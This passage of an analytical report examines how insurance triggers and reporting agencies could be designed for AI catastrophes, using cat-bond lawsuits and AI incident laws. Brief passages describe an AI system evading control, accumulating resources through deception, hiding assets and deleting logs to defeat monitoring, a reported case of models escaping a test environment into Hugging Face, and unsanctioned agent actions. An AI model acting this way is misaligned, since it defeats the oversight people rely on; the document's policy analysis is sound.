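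Combining several measures can correct for a badly chosen one, depending on the rule for combining them. The table extends the earlier example, in which catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Each measure detects 80% of catastrophes and gives a false alarm in 1% of years without one, and the measures' errors are independent.

| Rule | Catastrophes caught | False firings in quiet years | Firings that are real |
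|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| Both of two measures | 64% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Either of two measures | 96% | 1.99% | 50% |
| At least two of three measures | 90% | 0.03% | 98% |

Requiring every measure to be met nearly eliminates false firings but misses more than a third of catastrophes. The pandemic bonds used this kind of rule, with seven conditions by Meenan's count. If each condition held in 95% of real catastrophes, independently of the others, all seven would hold in only 70%. Accepting either of two measures misses fewer catastrophes but causes more false firings. The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single measure, and it needs no more judgement to apply. It is the best answer to the argument above, although it assumes that the measures err independently. Measures that use the same case reports, for example, tend to be wrong together,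 which removes most of the gain.

The third remedy adds a second layer that pays according to the actual loss. Doherty and Mahul, whose study the OECD also cites, suggested pairing an index bond with an indemnity policy that covers the difference. A reinsurer can also fill this role by paying the sponsor for its actual losses, collecting from the bond under the index and absorbing any gap. The parties can still argue about the loss without delaying the first payment.

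Jamaica had several layers of cover, totaling $1.6 billion, Meenan told Fortune. After Beryl it received a smaller payout from a Caribbean insurance pool, but Artemis describes that cover as parametric too, so the payout was not based on actual losses. The cash fund beside the pandemic bonds was closer to the remedy because its steering body could respond to an outbreak that the formula excluded. However, somebody has to finance a second layer, and it works better for payouts than for a yes-or-no forecast question.

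### What technical measures would miss for AI

All three remedies need something to measure, and AI has no established equivalent of central pressure. One candidate is the amount of money or computing power that an AI system controls. A trigger based on this amount would catch a system that quietly accumulated servers to escape human control. It would miss a system that acted through people it had deceived or paid, because the assets would be in their names, and a catastrophe that needed few resources, such as one caused by help with designing a pathogen. It would also fire if an investment firm let software manage billions of dollars with its clients' full consent. Drafters could exclude such cases by counting only resources held "without authorization", but someone would then have to judge what the owner authorized, which would make the trigger easier to dispute.

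Hours of outage are easier to measure, and a few insurers already have experience with cloud failures. But outages have many causes. Beven and colleagues recorded that Hurricane Beryl cut off power to almost 3 million people in the United States, which could have met a trigger for AI catastrophe based on customers without electricity. Such a trigger would also miss any harm that left the power on. An AI system that was stealing money or manipulating officials, for example, would need the networks to keep running.

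A third possible trigger is the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. A theft is a discrete event, and it could give warning before any harm occurred. But most thefts might lead to no harm, especially if the model was obsolete or the thief lacked the computers to run it. The trigger would also miss a catastrophe caused by the developer's own copy, or by a model whose weights were already public. It would miss undetected thefts too, and the developer, who is best placed to detect a theft, might have reasons not to report it. Weight theft is therefore a poor trigger for compensating losses, though it might be a reasonable one for starting an inspection.

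Nobody can yet estimate reliable error rates for these measures, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, by the actuary Xuan You, recommends showing buyers of parametric insurance how a trigger behaves across plausible events and where the payout may differ from the loss. Drafters could do the same for AI by listing past incidents, ordinary disasters and imagined catastrophes, and having the parties mark beforehand which ones should count. This would expose disagreements about the trigger's purpose while its wording could still change, though it would not yield a miss rate.

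Combining the measures would help less than the table suggests. A hurricane cannot alter a barometer, but a capable AI system might hide its assets and delete the logs that would reveal a theft. The measures would then fail together in the catastrophe they were meant to detect. A developer that controlled all the records could cause the same problem. At least one measure should therefore come from a source that neither the system nor its developer can easily influence, such as public health agencies' death counts, even though these would arrive after the harm.

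## Reporting agencies and the lawsuits over them

Public health agencies could supply an independent death count for an AI trigger, but they do not publish their figures to settle contracts. An agency may revise a figure late, leave an outdated one in place or change what it counts. Two lawsuits over catastrophe contracts concerned such problems. In one, investors lost $100 million after a reporting agency added two pages to a seven-month-old bulletin. In the other, a buyer did not receive $20 million after an agency left its estimate unchanged for almost two years.

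### What makes an agency suitable

A reporting agency suits a trigger if it has a published method, a schedule, a contract that obliges it to keep reporting, and no stake in the result. The method lets both parties work out beforehand how the agency would treat an unusual event. From the schedule, they can tell whether silence means nothing has changed or something has gone wrong. The contract gives them a remedy if the agency stops reporting, and an agency without a stake has no reason to prefer a high or low figure.

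Property Claim Services (PCS) and PERILS, which covers Australia among other places, both meet most of these requirements. Hargun (2022) explains in *Aeolus Re Ltd v CS ILS SICAV-SIF* that the market calls them "official" because they sell their estimates by subscription, license them for use in contracts and update them on a specified schedule. The "unofficial" publishers include two reinsurers that give their research away, Munich Re through NatCatSERVICE and Swiss Re through Sigma. They have no obligations to the parties of a contract that uses their figures, and they do not know its threshold.

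Public weather and earthquake agencies, such as the National Hurricane Center and the US Geological Survey, have no contract with the parties. Their advantages are that they measure every major event as part of their public duties and have no financial stake in the result. They still revise their readings, as happened with Hurricane Melissa's pressure.

Estimates of losses change far more than physical readings do, and they often rise. This rise, called loss creep, happens because insurers make their first estimates with little data and then receive more or larger claims than they expected. After the German floods of July 2021, for example, the country's insurance association raised its estimate from €4.5 billion to €8.2 billion within six months. An agency that publishes a single early estimate will therefore tend to make it too low.

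### Mariah Re and the Kansas bulletin

The insurer American Family Mutual sponsored the Mariah Re bonds in late 2010. According to Artemis' *Mariah Re catastrophe bond payout goes to litigation*, they were the first catastrophe bonds to cover only severe thunderstorms, including tornadoes. Their industry-loss trigger added up the losses from a year's storms. The lawsuit over the bonds concerned $100 million of investors' principal.

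PCS estimated the insured losses in each state, and AIR Worldwide was the calculation agent. The formula appears in Sullivan (2014), in *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co*, the opinion of the federal judge in New York who heard the case. In simplified form, each storm added this amount to the year's total:

storm's index value = sum over all affected states of (payout factor × insured loss in the state)

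Each state had a higher "metro" factor and a lower "non-metro" factor. AIR had to check the places that PCS named in its bulletins. If any part of a named place lay in a metropolitan county, the metro factor applied to the state's entire loss, so a single place name could raise the value given to all of it. Otherwise, the non-metro factor applied.

From 3 to 5 April 2011, a storm crossed the Midwest. PCS's bulletin of 5 April numbered it 42 and listed Kansas among the affected states, but did not name any towns there. The loss estimates then gradually rose. Artemis reported that one revision raised the storm's contribution to the bond's running total from $96.02 million to $125.5 million. On 2 November, PCS issued its final estimate, which put the losses in Kansas at $710 million, and said it would do no more surveys. The next day, it inserted two pages into the April bulletin that listed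 places in Kansas hit by hail or wind, including Leavenworth and Overland Park.

AIR found that some of these places were in metropolitan counties, and on 23 November it applied the metro factor to all $710 million. The switch added just over $118 million to the covered loss, according to Artemis' *S&P confirms Mariah Re Ltd. Series 2010-1 notes 100% loss of principal*. This implies that each dollar of loss in Kansas counted about 17 cents more than before. The investors lost their entire principal, and American Family asked for the money on 3 January 2012.

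The bond's liquidators sued American Family, PCS and AIR in July 2013. They mainly argued that PCS had departed from its "current business practices", which its licence agreement required it to follow when it distributed its reports. They said PCS had no precedent for revising a bulletin as it had, adding the towns after its final estimate, without the usual email to subscribers, and under the original April date. They also argued that AIR should have ignored the new pages because the contract barred changes after 2 November, and that American Family should not have taken the money when it knew of the alleged misconduct.

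Sullivan dismissed the case in September 2014 without a trial. At that stage, a US court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so he only had to decide whether the contracts forbade PCS from adding the towns, not why PCS had added them. He found that the contracts did not forbid it. An exhibit to the licence defined PCS's business practices, so PCS's past habits were irrelevant. The exhibit left the choice of affected areas to PCS's "judgment and sole discretion" and mentioned emails only for loss estimates. Another clause told PCS to correct any omission it discovered.

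The argument about the deadline failed because the cut-off of 2 November applied to the total insured loss from the storm, which was $1.355 billion both before and after the new pages appeared. Only the split between metro and non-metro losses had changed. AIR had to take the place names from the latest bulletins available on 16 November, five business days before its report. PCS added the towns between the two cut-off dates. American Family's contract let it withdraw "at any time" the money it was owed under the bond.

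In *Mariah Re Ltd. Ex Rel. Varga v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in a short order, for substantially the same reasons. The law firm Carlton Fields' *Court Of Appeals Affirms Rejection Of Claims Relating To Cat Bond* concluded that clear drafting matters. It does, but the documents were clear mostly about how much discretion PCS had. Sullivan thought the investors had gambled on the weather, lost, and turned to a game of "gotcha". Their bet also depended, probably without their realizing it, on whether PCS would ever name a town in Kansas.

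The opposite result would have been arbitrary too. Overland Park is a large suburb of Kansas City, so treating hail there as rural damage because a bulletin had left the suburb out would have measured the harm less accurately. The mistake was making so much money depend on a detail that PCS had no duty to report. Artemis' *Mariah Re cat bond litigation appeal thrown out by 2nd circuit* reported that deal structurers and law firms responded by describing the calculation process more clearly in later bonds.

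### Typhoon Jebi and the estimate that did not move

In July 2018, the reinsurer Aeolus Re bought protection through industry-loss swaps with seven funds managed by a Credit Suisse company. Aeolus paid upfront, and the funds put cash in trust accounts as collateral. If a windstorm in Japan before the end of the year cost insurers at least $12.5 billion, Aeolus would receive $20 million, even if it had no losses itself.

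The swaps also covered disasters elsewhere, with PCS as the reporting agency for the United States and PERILS for Australia. Neither covered Japan at the time, so the parties had to use an unofficial publisher. The funds suggested Sigma, or an average of Sigma and NatCatSERVICE. Aeolus insisted on NatCatSERVICE alone because most of its earlier swaps had used it. During the negotiations, a member of the funds' staff told Aeolus' broker that "NatCat reports only once per event".

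Typhoon Jebi hit Japan in early September 2018. Estimates of the insured loss kept rising for more than a year, as the figures in Hargun's judgment show.

| Date | Source | Estimate | At least $12.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2018 | Early estimate in the trade press | Up to $4.5 billion | No |
| December 2018 | Munich Re | $6 billion | No |
| 8 January 2019 | NatCatSERVICE | $9 billion | No |
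| August 2019 | PCS, in a trial report for Japan | $13 billion, then $14.5 billion | Yes |
| November 2019 | PCS | $13.7 billion | Yes |
| December 2019 | Sigma | $12.99 billion | Yes |
| November 2020 | NatCatSERVICE | $13 billion | Yes |
| 31 December 2021 | CLIX, another loss index | $12.052 billion | No |

Only the NatCatSERVICE figure counted. The swaps were due to end in early July 2020 if that figure was below $10 billion (80% of the threshold) on 30 June. It was still $9 billion, so the swaps ended on 6 July. NatCatSERVICE raised its estimate to $13 billion about four months later.

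Aeolus relied on the contract's fallback, a reporting-disruption clause. The clause applied if the agency ceased to provide any loss reports, or if it changed its methods or reporting so much that its estimates no longer suited the contract's purpose. The parties then had to replace the agency by the following steps, moving to the next one whenever a step failed:

1. The parties try to agree on a recognized agency with the most similar method.
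2. They accept a replacement that the old agency has announced, if the calculation agent finds its method similar enough.
3. After 45 days, the calculation agent asks five independent dealers. If at least three reply and at least two name the same agency, that agency takes over.
4. After 60 days, the calculation agent chooses.

This procedure is thorough, but it starts only once someone decides that a disruption has occurred. The funds were the calculation agent, so that decision was theirs, and finding a disruption could have cost them $20 million.

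Aeolus argued that the parties, or a court if they disagreed, should decide whether the agency had stopped reporting or changed its methods. Hargun rejected this because splitting such closely related questions between two decision-makers made little commercial sense, and a lawsuit could hardly finish within the clause's 60 days. The contract required the funds to decide "in good faith and a commercially reasonable manner". Under English law, which governed the swaps, he took this to mean that a court could overturn their decision only if no reasonable party could have made it.

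Aeolus had some evidence of a change. NatCatSERVICE used to publish an annual report of about 60 pages, and Aeolus said the service had switched to a short online fact sheet in 2019. According to a methodology document from March 2018, the loss values in NatCatSERVICE's database were "not static" and changed whenever new information justified it. NatCatSERVICE had not raised its estimate for Jebi, although Sigma and PCS had both raised theirs.

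Eduard Held, the funds' expert and a co-founder of PERILS, examined 382 disasters covered by NatCatSERVICE's annual reports from 2012 to 2021 and found later updates for only 11, or about 3%. Only three of those updates had appeared in an annual report, so a longer report would probably not have helped Aeolus. The methodology document did not say when the service would publish a revised value, and Aeolus' own portfolio manager had not known of the document when he chose the service. NatCatSERVICE had also continued to report on other disasters, and brokers were still proposing it for new swaps in early 2020. Hargun concluded that its silence about Jebi was normal. Aeolus' failure to tell the funds of any suspected disruption while the swaps were running also counted against it. In May 2022, he dismissed Aeolus' claim and declared that the funds were entitled to their collateral.

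Held's count is good evidence of the service's habits, but weaker evidence for an event as large as Jebi, because larger losses give more reason for an update. Held therefore also looked at the other four of Japan's five largest disasters from 2011 to 2019 and found no general practice of updating those either. The funds' own forecast was less reliable. In August 2019 the actuarial firm Milliman told them there was a two-thirds chance that NatCatSERVICE or Sigma would publish a figure above $12.5 billion in time. The head of the Credit Suisse company thought neither was likely to update. Sigma did update four months later, but the test was whether his view was irrational, and Milliman had based its analysis mainly on Sigma's record.

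Munich Re also had a possible conflict of interest as the source, because it was paying claims for Jebi itself. A May 2019 headline that Aeolus put in evidence attributed a €267 million drop in Munich Re's profits to loss creep from the typhoon, but the estimate on Munich Re's free service stayed at $9 billion for another 18 months. The judgment records no allegation that Munich Re held the figure down, and the company had little reason to care about other people's swaps. Still, drafters can't assume that a reinsurer is neutral about the size of a disaster it insures.

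Aeolus would probably have been paid under either of the funds' original suggestions. If the swaps had relied on Sigma alone, its December 2019 figure of $12.99 billion would have met the threshold. An average of the two services would have been about $11 billion in June 2020, enough to keep the swaps open past July. It would have risen to about $13 billion in November, before the contract's reporting period for Japan ended on 31 December.

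It is also uncertain whether the trigger missed a disaster it should have caught. CLIX's estimate at the end of 2021 was below $12.5 billion, but the last figures listed for PCS, Sigma and NatCatSERVICE were above that amount.

### What a fallback should cover

The reporting-disruption clause covered an agency that stopped or changed, but not one that carried on as usual while others learned more. A fallback for stale figures would fill this gap. For example, a contract could list three agencies and use the median of their latest estimates if the main agency's figure was more than a year old and both of the others differed from it by at least 20%. By mid-January 2020, NatCatSERVICE's $9 billion was a year old and the other two estimates were more than 40% higher. The median would have been $12.99 billion, and Aeolus would have been paid. The seller would charge more for this rule because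 it removes some of the misses that benefit the seller.

To allow for slow estimates, the Jebi swaps would have stayed open for longer if the figure had been at least $10 billion. But this extension relied on the same outdated figure as the trigger, so any rule that extends a deadline should use a second source. Jebi's estimates took about 11 months to pass $12.5 billion at PCS, 15 at Sigma and 26 at NatCatSERVICE. Drafters should therefore choose an original window that fits the type of disaster and the agency's record of revising its figures.

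The court in Mariah Re treated PCS's past behaviour as irrelevant because a licence agreement defined its practices. Nobody in the Jebi case had a contract with NatCatSERVICE, so the court used the agency's past behaviour as the main evidence of what the parties should have expected. Parties who license their source should therefore negotiate how much discretion the agency has, and those who use a free source should study its history before they sign. Much of what Held counted was already public in 2018.

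Every input to the formula, including labels and place names, also needs a cut-off date. One date for all of them would have prevented the argument over Kansas, although it might have locked in a less accurate result. Drafters can also forget currency. Japan's insurance association published the claims it had paid for Jebi in yen, and the two sides gave the court figures of $10.7 billion for October 2019 and $9.6 billion for December. Paid claims rarely fall by a tenth in two months, so the gap probably comes from the currency conversion.

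A calculation agent with no money at stake would remove the most obvious weakness in the Jebi contracts. AIR had no money at stake in Mariah Re, and the lawsuit there failed at the first stage. If a party to the contract must do the calculation, the contract can send disputed decisions to an independent expert with a deadline to decide sooner than a court would. It can also require anyone who suspects a disruption to report it within a fixed period, so that neither side waits to see how the figures turn out.

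Finally, the contract should say who holds the money during a dispute. American Family had its $100 million in early 2012 and kept it during more than three years of dispute. In the Jebi case, Aeolus refused to release the collateral in July 2020, and the funds were still in court over it almost two years later.

### Who could report AI harm

No organization does for AI what PCS does for hurricanes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the existing definitions, databases and reporting rules and found them inconsistent at almost every stage. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which somebody alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases in the news. Some regulators will receive reports from developers. CyberAcuView, a company insurers founded to pool data on cyber claims, could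 in principle extend its work to AI. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to their internal work.

| Candidate | What it records | Duty to report | Who can limit the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses, partly from public submissions | None to the parties of a contract | Developers, by keeping their logs private |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harms that reputable media report | None to the parties of a contract | Developers, by keeping their logs private |
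| Regulators | Serious incidents | Developers must report to them by law | Developers, who write the reports |
| CyberAcuView | Insurers' cyber claims | Only what a licence might require | The insurers that supply the data |
| Evaluators inside the laboratories | What they find in a developer's systems and practices | They publish their own findings | The developer, through redactions |

The two public databases resemble NatCatSERVICE in many ways. They are free, they exist to help people learn from failures, and nobody pays them to settle contracts. Their counts also depend on how much attention AI receives. The AI Incident Database has used a leaderboard to encourage more reports. This is sensible for research, but it means that a rise in the count could reflect keener volunteers. People who have bet on the count could also submit reports. The database hosts several systems for classifying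 incidents because reasonable people may classify the same case differently, and according to Sidhu and colleagues, no system has been applied to all of its entries. A trigger could use these databases to list candidate events, but not to supply the number that decides a payment.

Public incident databases also lack the evidence needed to explain an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that voluntary public databases usually leave out sensitive material, such as an AI agent's written reasoning before it acted. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give these to investigators on request. A reporting agency for AI would need a contractual right to obtain these records. Even with full access, it may not find the cause quickly. When an April 2025 update made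 OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

Unlike the databases, regulators can legally require companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines would provide a rough schedule. But the company that writes the report has a stake in it and may not know that anything has happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

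European reports, like PCS's estimates, would raise the question of which version counts. Under the European Commission's template, companies give a likely cause in the first report and the definitive cause in the final one. A contract that used the first report would pay sooner but less accurately than one that used the final report. In either case, the regulator would have to publish something, because a trigger cannot rely on a confidential file. A yes-or-no statement on whether an incident met the legal definition might be enough and would reveal little about the company's technology.

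CyberAcuView resembles PCS more closely, since both depend on data from insurers. It might be able to estimate the insured losses from an AI disaster in dollars, but not the uninsured ones. A catastrophe that killed many people but produced few cyber claims would add little to its estimate. Insurers also sponsor cyber bonds, so they would gain from a high estimate. An agency can reduce this problem by combining data from many companies, so that no single one has much influence over the total.

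Among the candidates, only the evaluators have regular access to the evidence that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

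Such powers may be reasonable for research, but they could stop a trigger from working. A redaction might cover the one fact on which the payment depends, and NatCatSERVICE's revision of Jebi shows that a four-month delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Parties who want to use an evaluator would need a separate agreement barring the developer from redacting or delaying a short finding on whether the specified event occurred. The agreement should also name a successor in case the developer withdraws access. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can depend on it, because without access the evaluator has nothing to report.

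Evaluators would still be no better placed than anyone else to measure the damage an incident did in the outside world. Public health agencies or an insurance-loss index could measure that harm, while evaluators reported what happened inside the developer's systems. The OECD's member governments pay for its monitor, and China is not a member, so a treaty that relied on it would give one side's governments control over the monitor's budget. The parties could instead pay an agency jointly and in advance, with enough money in trust to cover the whole contract. The agency could then keep reporting even if a developer went bankrupt or a government left the treaty.

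## How much harm, and what counts as one event

An agency needs a definition of what to count, even if it has secure funding and full access to the evidence. Legislators and officials have written several for AI. California and New York set thresholds for the number of victims and the dollar amount of damage, while the European Union and the OECD list kinds of harm without a minimum number. They wrote these definitions to get developers to report incidents or to help governments compare them. No one stands to lose $200 million if an incident meets one of the definitions, so lawyers have had little reason to test the wording.

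### What the texts require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, the law is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

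- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Developers must report the harm that results when such a risk materializes, but the law sets numerical thresholds only for the risk. Suppose a model helps somebody release a toxic gas that could foreseeably have killed hundreds of people, and it kills 12. A prosecutor could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized. The developer could reply that it had not, since there were fewer than 51 victims. A contract can avoid this argument by setting its threshold in deaths that have occurred.

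The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's definition almost word for word, including this ambiguity. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller harms. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of even one person or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), providers of high-risk systems were to start reporting such incidents in August 2026. But in July 2026 an amending regulation moved most duties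 for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* links this grace period to incident reporting as well. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty to report serious incidents for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

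The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is not legally binding, is the broadest. It resembles the EU's list but leaves out the word "serious" and adds harm to communities.

| Text | People | Property | What counts as one incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "A single incident", undefined | In force |
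| RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm", with no amount | "An incident or malfunctioning" | Postponed for most high-risk systems |
| OECD | Any injury or harm to health | Any harm | An event, a circumstance or a "series of events" | Definition only |

The same event can therefore count under one text and not another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the breach to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. Yet *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the breach as reportable in the EU, though it warns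 that the next one might not be.

### Injury and indirect harm

SB 53 does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" for victims of a stolen model and "serious physical injury" for the most urgent reports. A victim's lawyer could argue that legislators left out "bodily" and "physical" on purpose, so that psychological injury counts. A developer could answer that the legislators were just inconsistent. If psychological injury does count, the number of victims could be large. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot seriously injured one in 5,000 of them, there would be 100 victims, but it would be hard to call their injuries a single incident.

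The phrase "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" probably allows deaths and serious injuries to be added together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage cannot be combined, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither condition.

European wording leaves more to judgement. DLA Piper (2025) reports that many of the terms are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticized them. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists factors for assessing property damage, including how significant the property was and how permanent the damage is, and for environmental damage it refers to existing directives that presume long-lasting or irreversible damage. These factors help a regulator explain a decision but would not help two opponents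 predict it.

Deaths are easier to count than injuries. A contract that covers injuries could count only those that led to something observable, such as a hospital stay of at least three nights. This creates basis risk, because hospitals fill up in a disaster and send people home early. Both counts need an end date, since some victims of radiation, for example, die years later.

The word "indirectly" affects both what counts as a cause and how much harm is counted. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction under the draft guidance can include an AI system's downtime. If a power cut disabled a hospital's diagnostic system and a patient died while waiting, the death could be a serious incident even though the system had made no error. Whatever test of causation the parties choose, they also need to say how far down the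 causal chain they will count harm. The terms of the COVID-19 bet, for example, excluded indirect deaths.

### Which dollars count

A billion dollars can mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose a cyberattack destroys equipment and data worth $700 million and stops businesses from earning $2.4 billion. Insurers pay $900 million of the total, and the victims' shares lose $15 billion in value.

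| Measure | What it includes | Amount | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Destroyed equipment and data | $0.7 billion | No |
| Insured loss | Claims that insurers pay | $0.9 billion | No |
| Economic loss | Property damage and lost income | $3.1 billion | Yes |
| Market value | The fall in share prices | $15 billion | Yes |

SB 53 uses the first measure, but what counts is unclear because "property" can be "tangible or intangible". A company might claim that its lost contracts were intangible property. An insured-loss figure would be easier to verify if an agency like PCS published one, but the same attack would produce a lower figure in a country where few businesses have cyber insurance.

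Market value is the quickest and most public of the four measures, but the worst guide to harm. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American systems at much lower cost. Technology shares fell, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than $500 billion in market value in one day. That is over 500 times the threshold of a trigger that counts any financial loss above $1 billion resulting from the release of an AI model. But the release destroyed nothing; shares fell because investors expected lower profits at some companies, whose customers could expect lower prices.

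Both state laws deal with this by excluding "loss of value of equity" from property damage. The exclusion also prevents double counting. If an attack destroys a factory worth $2 billion, the owner's shares might fall by the same amount, but the total loss is still $2 billion. However, the exclusion covers only equity, so a claimant could still try to count a collapse in the price of bonds or a currency. A contract should exclude every change in market price unless the asset itself has been stolen or destroyed.

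Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what $744 million buys today, so an attack that did about a quarter less damage in real terms would meet the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to review some of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model", but not the dollar threshold. A long contract could tie the sum to a named consumer price index.

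### One event or several

None of these laws defines the word "incident", and Sidhu and colleagues list where one incident begins and ends among the field's open problems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these affected the EU. The answer depends on what the companies count as one incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. That could be 19 incidents, up to ten if each run counts at most once, or one if every agent had the same flaw.

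Whether a party wants one event or two depends on whether the contract sets a threshold for payment or a limit on it. Suppose two attacks, 20 minutes apart, each destroy $700 million of a company's property, and the company has both a catastrophe bond and an insurance policy. If the bond pays only for an event above $1 billion, the company will argue that there was one event, because neither attack alone reaches the threshold. If the policy covers up to $1 billion per event, the company will argue under that contract that there were two, because that raises the payment from $1 billion to $1.4 billion.

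Reinsurers can group losses from a storm with an hours clause, which treats losses within a fixed period as one event. The length of the period can decide the outcome. Suppose an attack lasts six days and destroys $300 million of property on the first day, then $250 million, $200 million, $200 million, $150 million and $100 million. A 72-hour clause produces two events, of $750 million and $450 million, while a 168-hour clause produces one event of $1.2 billion. A fixed period works for storms because they pass, but it works less well for software attacks, since criminals may use the same flaw against one company in March and another in June.

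Grouping by cause avoids that problem, but the parties then have to agree on which cause to use. If five gangs use one software flaw to steal $2 billion from 40 companies, with equal takings per gang and equal losses per company, counting by victim gives 40 events of $50 million, counting by gang gives five of $400 million, and counting by flaw gives one of $2 billion. Only the last would meet a $1 billion threshold. Treating the AI model as the cause would group even more widely, because every crime committed with a popular chatbot could count as one event.

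The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires this kind of addition from banks and other financial firms, which must combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues describe several thresholds for a failure: affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting at least two EU countries, and costing more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these from its own records. The rule would be harder to apply across companies, because no single company sees the others' failures.

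### Five outages in one week

A hypothetical case shows how much the grouping rule matters. Suppose that in one week, outages hit an office-software company, a bank, a phone maker and an intelligence agency, and a network fault at an aviation authority grounds every flight in the country. Investigators find no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

A rule that groups all outages within seven days would count this as one enormous event, while a root-cause rule would count five. The root-cause rule gives the better answer on that evidence, but it needs a default, because finding no evidence of a link doesn't prove there was none. A contract could treat outages as separate unless a named investigator finds a common cause by a set date. This default would favor the side that would have to pay, just as the absence of a finding favored Pinker in his bet with Rees.

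AI could complicate the choice of cause. Suppose the intelligence agency had hurried to patch a software flaw that an AI system found, and the patch caused its outage. If the parties had defined the cause as "a malfunction of an AI system", none of the five outages would clearly qualify. If their definition had included "directly or indirectly" and "the use of AI", the agency's outage probably would qualify, and lawyers would investigate whether hurried patches had also caused the other four.

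The kind of harm matters too. In a nationwide grounding, airlines and passengers mostly lose income and time, so SB 53's property measure would miss most of the harm. The EU's wording requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, so it would exclude a grounding, which ends when flights resume. The OECD's definition requires only a disruption, so it would cover the aviation authority's fault if AI had played any part.

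### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues checked how criteria of this kind perform on real cases. They wanted to know which AI incidents call for an international response. Starting with 27 candidate dimensions from AI rules and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, they arrived at eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
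3. Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a loss of control by the developer? If so, it escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it have the same root cause as earlier incidents within a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. Did a recognized kind of harm occur, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
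7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident assessment can have one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The assessors went through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

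| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people, including children | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | 1.5 million access tokens, with little known harm |
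| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms across several companies |
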